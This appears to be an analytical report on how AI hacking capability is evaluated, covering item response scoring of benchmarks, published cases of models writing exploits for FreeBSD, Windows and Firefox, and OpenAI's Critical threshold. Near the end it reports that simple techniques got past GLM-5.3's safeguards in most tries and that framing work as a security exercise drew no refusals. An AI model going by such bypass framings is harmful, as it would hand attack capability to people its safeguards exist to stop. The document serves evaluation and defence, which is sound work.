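Evaluators already use these statistical models on security tasks, but mostly to compare AI models rather than to grade exploits. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, combines results from different benchmarks with a method based on item response theory. Its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 used 35 models and 16 benchmarks across five fields, including hacking. Each 200 points on the resulting scale triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so if one model has a 30% chance, another with 200 more points has about a 56% chance. CAISI and AISI later used a similar method to summarise the hacking ability of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

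*SecProbe* (2026) uses an item response model to choose which security tasks to give a coding agent, so that it can estimate the agent's ability with fewer tasks. Switching to the simpler Rasch model or to a more complex one hardly changed the ranking of agents, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.98. Of the 20 tasks selected, 16 and 18 stayed the same, respectively. The choice of model therefore seems to matter little here, but these results don't show that the task difficulties would stay the same with different agents.

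*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested defence by having eleven agents find and repair flaws that the researchers had inserted into real programs. The results illustrate the limits of a single ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 64%, but Opus repaired 33 programs that Astra failed to repair in four attempts, and Astra repaired 17 that Opus never did. Luck accounts for some of this. The best agent also varied with the type of flaw and the programming language, which is consistent with the agents having different strengths.

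### Difficulty relative to the models tested

An item response model can't give an exact difficulty for a task that every solver fails unless it makes added assumptions. Without them, it can only show that the task is too hard for those solvers. Astra and Sol left at least 106 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges unsolved between them, so their results can't be used to rank those challenges by difficulty. In *CWE-bench*, 20 of the 250 tasks were unsolved by any of the 11 agents.

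On Zero Energy, Sol always failed and both versions of Astra always succeeded in their completed runs, which shows only that the range's difficulty lies somewhere between their abilities. Testing a model of intermediate ability would help to narrow this down. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* recommends using models with a wide spread of abilities for this reason.

The estimates also reflect anything else that makes models fail. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that they may include the effects of a task's feasibility, how strictly it is graded, how familiar it is to the models, and random noise. For instance, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if a safety filter blocks it, so a task that often triggers such filters would look hard even if the model could do it easily.

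Adding more models may not remove these errors, because models often learn from similar data and may share the same weaknesses. A new model with different training could easily solve some tasks rated hard. If a model has seen a task's solution in training, including its result makes the task look easier than it would be for a solver that hadn't seen the solution.

Finally, the difficulty scores don't directly measure human effort. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a difficulty of 3 doesn't by itself correspond to any number of hours. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues that found a linear relationship between estimated difficulty and the logarithm of human completion time. If the same relationship holds for exploits, evaluators could time experts on some tasks and use those times to convert the rest of the scale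 into hours, although timings for the hardest exploits are scarce.

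## Published claims about AI-made exploits and the risk thresholds they feed

By April 2026, Anthropic's existing hacking tests were mostly too easy for Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore described what the model had done to real software. It favoured zero-days because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. Other evaluators have since published similar case reports, and OpenAI used its own reports when it decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in its safety policy.

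Published reports of AI-made exploits cover different models and targets. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models recent patches for Firefox and Windows. OpenAI and Irregular each described a browser exploit that Astra wrote. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises tests in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model that anyone can download, to attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

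The table shows what each account discloses about one case.

| | FreeBSD server (Carlini and colleagues) | Windows kernel (Xiao and colleagues) | Browser (Irregular) | Browser (OpenAI) | Firefox (Ament and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 |
| Target version | Not stated, but the flaw is public | Windows Server 2025 | Withheld | Withheld | Six releases |
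| Defences | On, but the main ones didn't apply | On | Content sandbox off | Some missing at first | On |
| Information supplied | Source code | Patch and advisory, no source code | No hint of a flaw | Source code and web access | Published fixes |
| Human help | None after the request | None | Not stated | None beyond the goal | None after the first instruction |
| Attempts | Not stated | Three per flaw | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the summary |
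| Reliability | Not stated | Had to work again on a fresh machine | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the summary |
| Cost | Not stated | About $2,000 per exploit | Not stated | Not stated | About $1,000 per version |

### Defences that were off or didn't apply

Carlini and colleagues write that the zero-day exploits they discuss worked with "all defenses enabled". Their main example is a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. The flaw lets someone without an account take complete control of the machine over the internet. Mythos Preview found and exploited it within several hours, with no help after the initial request.

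The mitigations that would normally stop such an attack didn't apply to this flaw. FreeBSD's build settings add stack canaries to only some functions, and the faulty function wasn't one of them. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise its kernel's location in memory. Carlini and colleagues explain this and call the exploit relatively straightforward. The exploit is good evidence that the model can find a serious flaw and exploit it without help, but weak evidence that it can defeat mitigations.

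Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen exploits that chained two to four flaws to get past the Linux kernel's defences, but each started from an ordinary account on the machine. The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's defences stopped it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans.

In the report's most quoted result, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times for flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, while Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. According to a footnote, the target imitated part of Firefox without the browser's process sandbox or other defence-in-depth mitigations, which makes this a weaker test than attacking the full browser. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, not separate flaws. The comparison is still informative because both models faced the same reduced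 target.

Astra's browser exploit in Irregular's tests has the same limitation, because Irregular had switched off the content sandbox. Irregular notes that a complete attack would ordinarily need a second exploit to escape the sandbox. Apple's maximum Safari bounty for escaping the sandbox is 30 times its maximum for running code inside it, which suggests how much the second exploit can matter.

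In a separate browser test run by OpenAI, Astra did escape the sandbox. It first succeeded after 29 hours, but experts found that the build lacked some of the public version's defences. OpenAI asked it to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. This is a rare published figure for how much work missing defences saved an agent, but it is a rough one, because OpenAI doesn't name the defences and Astra also had to adjust its exploit to a different build.

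### Starting access and human help

A sandbox escape on its own can be misleading too. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists several that the model found, and explains that each report assumes an attacker has already taken over the confined process through another bug. The model was allowed to change Firefox's code, as long as the changed code ran only inside that process. Finding these flaws is valuable because random testing rarely exposes them, but an attacker would still need a separate bug to exploit them.

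One of Astra's phone zero-days also required existing access. On an up-to-date device, it let an app that already had permission to read text messages alter or delete them without permission to do so. This is a much smaller step than taking over a phone from a web page.

Human help can change a claim in a similar way. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview found flaws in several browsers and used them to gain control of memory by itself. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to make the attacks more severe. In one case they added a sandbox escape and a further exploit, so that an attacker could write to the operating system's kernel if a victim just visited a web page. "Autonomous" therefore describes only the model's earlier work, not this more alarming result.

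The FreeBSD flaw allows a more direct comparison of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An independent company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit it, but only with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview needed none. Graders would miss this difference if they looked only at the finished exploit and didn't record who helped.

### Attempts and cost

GLM-5.3 broke into all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. For each, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Ament and colleagues put the computing cost at about $1,000 per version. They spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. They spent a similar amount on Chrome without success.

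The figures cover different costs. Once the setup exists, attacking the next release costs about $1,000. Dividing all the Firefox spending by six gives about $17,000, and including Chrome raises that to about $33,000. A criminal wouldn't need Epoch AI's offline environment, so getting started could cost much less than $100,000, but it would cost more than $1,000 for anyone who had to work out the method first.

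The published fixes weren't enough by themselves either. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), GLM-5.3 got simple tools, everything public up to the release date and an instruction to look for fixes that hadn't reached the stable version. It chose the flaws and the route itself. Firefox's protections still blocked the file, and every attack on the most recent versions needed a separate flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

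The second flaw makes the result more impressive in one respect, because the attack needed a zero-day as well as the N-day work of turning a patch into an exploit. It also makes the result less impressive, because the six successful attacks share a crucial stage and so aren't six independent tests. They also don't show that GLM-5.3 could do the same to Firefox 159.

In a search for new flaws, the cost of the successful run can be even more misleading. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD during a run that cost less than $50. That was one of a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure only makes sense in hindsight. The flaw lets an attacker crash the machine but not take it over, so even the larger figure isn't the cost of an exploit that gives control.

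Xiao and colleagues report a cost of $15,700 for eight Windows exploits, or about $2,000 each. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the system, and the model had to work without source code. They also report that Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, but that figure adds the fastest of three attempts at a crash to the fastest of three attempts at an exploit, so a single attempt at each would usually take longer. The target was also only Firefox's JavaScript engine, run without the rest of the browser.

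Clock time can also understate the amount of work. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra could use up to 64 subagents. If all 64 had worked throughout the first 29 hours, they would have used about 1,850 hours of agent time.

### Experts' ratings and comparisons

Anthropic hired security contractors to check the flaws that Mythos Preview reported. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. They disagreed on about 22 reports, about four of them by more than one level.

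The 89% agreement is encouraging, but it is probably weaker evidence than it looks. The contractors checked finished reports, which is easier than rating the flaws without seeing anyone else's answer. Anthropic also sends its highest-severity findings for review, so many of the reports may have had the same rating. If the model and the contractors each put 80% of reports in one category and the rest in another, they would agree on 68% by chance, and 89% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.66. The ratings also measure severity, so they don't show whether the model or the contractors can judge how hard an exploit is to write.

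Microsoft's exploitability ratings come closer to measuring difficulty. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of the 14, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that ratings calibrated to human researchers may need to change. But these proofs of concept only had to crash Windows. The model also crashed it with five of the seven higher-rated flaws, so the ratings didn't separate easily triggered flaws from harder ones.

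The fairer test would be to compare how many of the eight full exploits were for higher-rated flaws and how many were for lower-rated ones. Xiao and colleagues mention one for a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely" but don't give the full breakdown. Even that exploit wouldn't prove Microsoft's forecast wrong, because the forecast depends on what attackers choose to do.

After reviewing the results, Seunghyun Lee judged Mythos Preview to be on par with a competent human browser security researcher, according to Developments Today's *Benchmarking a more dangerous capability frontier*, which draws on The Decoder's reporting. Lee co-created ExploitBench and has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities.

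Lee is unusually well qualified to make that comparison, but ExploitBench gave the model a description of each bug and its patch, so the comparison covers exploiting known flaws in one program, not finding new ones. Nobody gave a human researcher the same 41 bugs, and "competent" could mean anything from someone who would exploit a few of them to someone who would exploit most. Mythos Preview's runs cost about $300 each on average, so timing a person on the same bugs would also have shown which was cheaper.

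Carlini and colleagues also say that expert penetration testers, who break into systems to test their security, estimated that exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken weeks. The report doesn't identify the exploits or explain how the testers made their estimates.

Without a scale, descriptions of a model can vary widely even when everyone agrees that it has improved. Carlini and colleagues called Mythos Preview "a watershed moment for security". AISI's introduction to its own tests, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when performance was already improving rapidly.

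### Why expert accounts are still worth having

A detailed write-up lets readers regrade an exploit's difficulty. A results table might have listed the FreeBSD case as complete control of a server over the internet without an account, which sounds extremely hard. Readers learn only from the written explanation that canaries and randomisation didn't apply. Anthropic's researchers also write there that, from the source code alone, they might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable because they would have expected a canary to stop the attack.

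Experts can also recognise an unusually good solution that automatic checks would miss, as Lee did with one of Mythos Preview's V8 exploits. In April there was little alternative to expert accounts like Lee's because, according to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model.

The greatest weakness of these accounts is that the developer chooses which cases to describe. Mythos Preview picked 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 known Linux ones and exploited more than half of them. Carlini and colleagues then wrote up the two exploits they thought best demonstrated the model's abilities. They give the total, which many case reports omit, and disclose that both exploits needed a permission unavailable on most hardened machines. They also say that the model has written equally complex zero-day exploits that don't need that permission.

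Readers couldn't check that last claim at the time, because over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its files. Once it releases a file, anyone can confirm that the file matches its fingerprint and so existed in April. This makes it harder to invent an exploit afterwards, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a fingerprint doesn't show what a file contains. Readers can't use it to judge how difficult an exploit was until the file is public.

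### What OpenAI means by Critical

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level of hacking ability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

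Much depends on the meaning of "hardened", which OpenAI uses without defining it in its announcement and in the cyber section of Astra's system card. The word could mean that the default defences are on, that an administrator has added more, or that the design leaves no easy way in. Carlini and colleagues applied "fully hardened" to a set of systems that included a FreeBSD kernel without address randomisation. Irregular reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets" by the same model that OpenAI says broke a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

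The other terms are vague too. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", or whether a strategy is "novel" if it combines known techniques in a new order, which is what most human exploit writers do. "All severity levels" adds little about difficulty, because a flaw of the highest severity may take only one request to exploit. "Without human intervention" is the clearest term, since an evaluator can check the record for human help.

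### How OpenAI decided about Astra

In early August, OpenAI announced that Astra's results in preliminary tests were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It slowed the model's development while it added safeguards. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that the model met the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI released it two days later, at first allowing only a small group of testers to use it for advanced security work.

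OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the system card cite several kinds of evidence:

- Benchmarks of known flaws, including ExploitBench, where memorised bugs may have inflated Astra's perfect score.
- Sandbox Bench, an internal test of software similar to that in OpenAI's own systems. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, but the software normally has further layers of protection around it.
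- Irregular's tests. Astra solved far more FrontierCyber challenges than Sol but none of the seven rated Elite. (At its success rate on Hard challenges, it would have had only about a 3% chance of missing all seven.)
- Tests supervised by OpenAI's own experts, in which Astra attacked a browser and an operating system.

OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave to each, but the expert-supervised tests were probably decisive, because only they clearly combined unknown flaws, widely used software with its defences on and no human guidance. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Besides the browser exploit, Astra found several new flaws in the operating system and gained full administrator control from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

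Two targets are weak evidence for "many", though. OpenAI also withheld the products' names, configurations and exploit details to protect people who hadn't yet installed a fix. That is a good reason, but without those details outsiders can't judge how well defended the targets were or how often Astra failed. The decision still looks sensible as a precaution, because wrongly calling a model Critical mostly leads to delay and extra restrictions, while missing a dangerous one could do far more harm. AISI later found that Astra could repeatedly break into Zero Energy, which supports OpenAI's second condition even though a router mistake made the attack easier.

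Case reports also influenced Anthropic's release plans. Cheng and colleagues name Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for giving it first to selected defenders instead of the public.

### What governments have asked for

Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said the company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. A classified process could keep its tasks out of training data for longer, but outsiders could not check how hard the tasks were.

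Some of what happened after the deadline is public. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability published on 17 September, CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

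Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Epoch AI later encountered no refusals in its Firefox work, which it had presented to the model as a security exercise.

Government assessments, like others, can be limited by benchmarks that become too easy. CAISI measured the hacking ability of the earlier GLM-5.2 with CTF-Archive, a set of capture-the-flag problems, and ExploitBench, which had become too easy for Astra by September.

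CSIS recommends that CAISI work with other agencies, national laboratories and independent experts on tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. It also wants agencies that buy advanced models to require repeated evaluations, incident reports and audit logs. Its list of what an evaluation should measure includes the actor's existing resources, the obstacle the model removes and any human help still needed. The list doesn't specifically mention which defences were active or how many attempts failed, although those details would have changed how readers understood several of the exploits reported in 2026.
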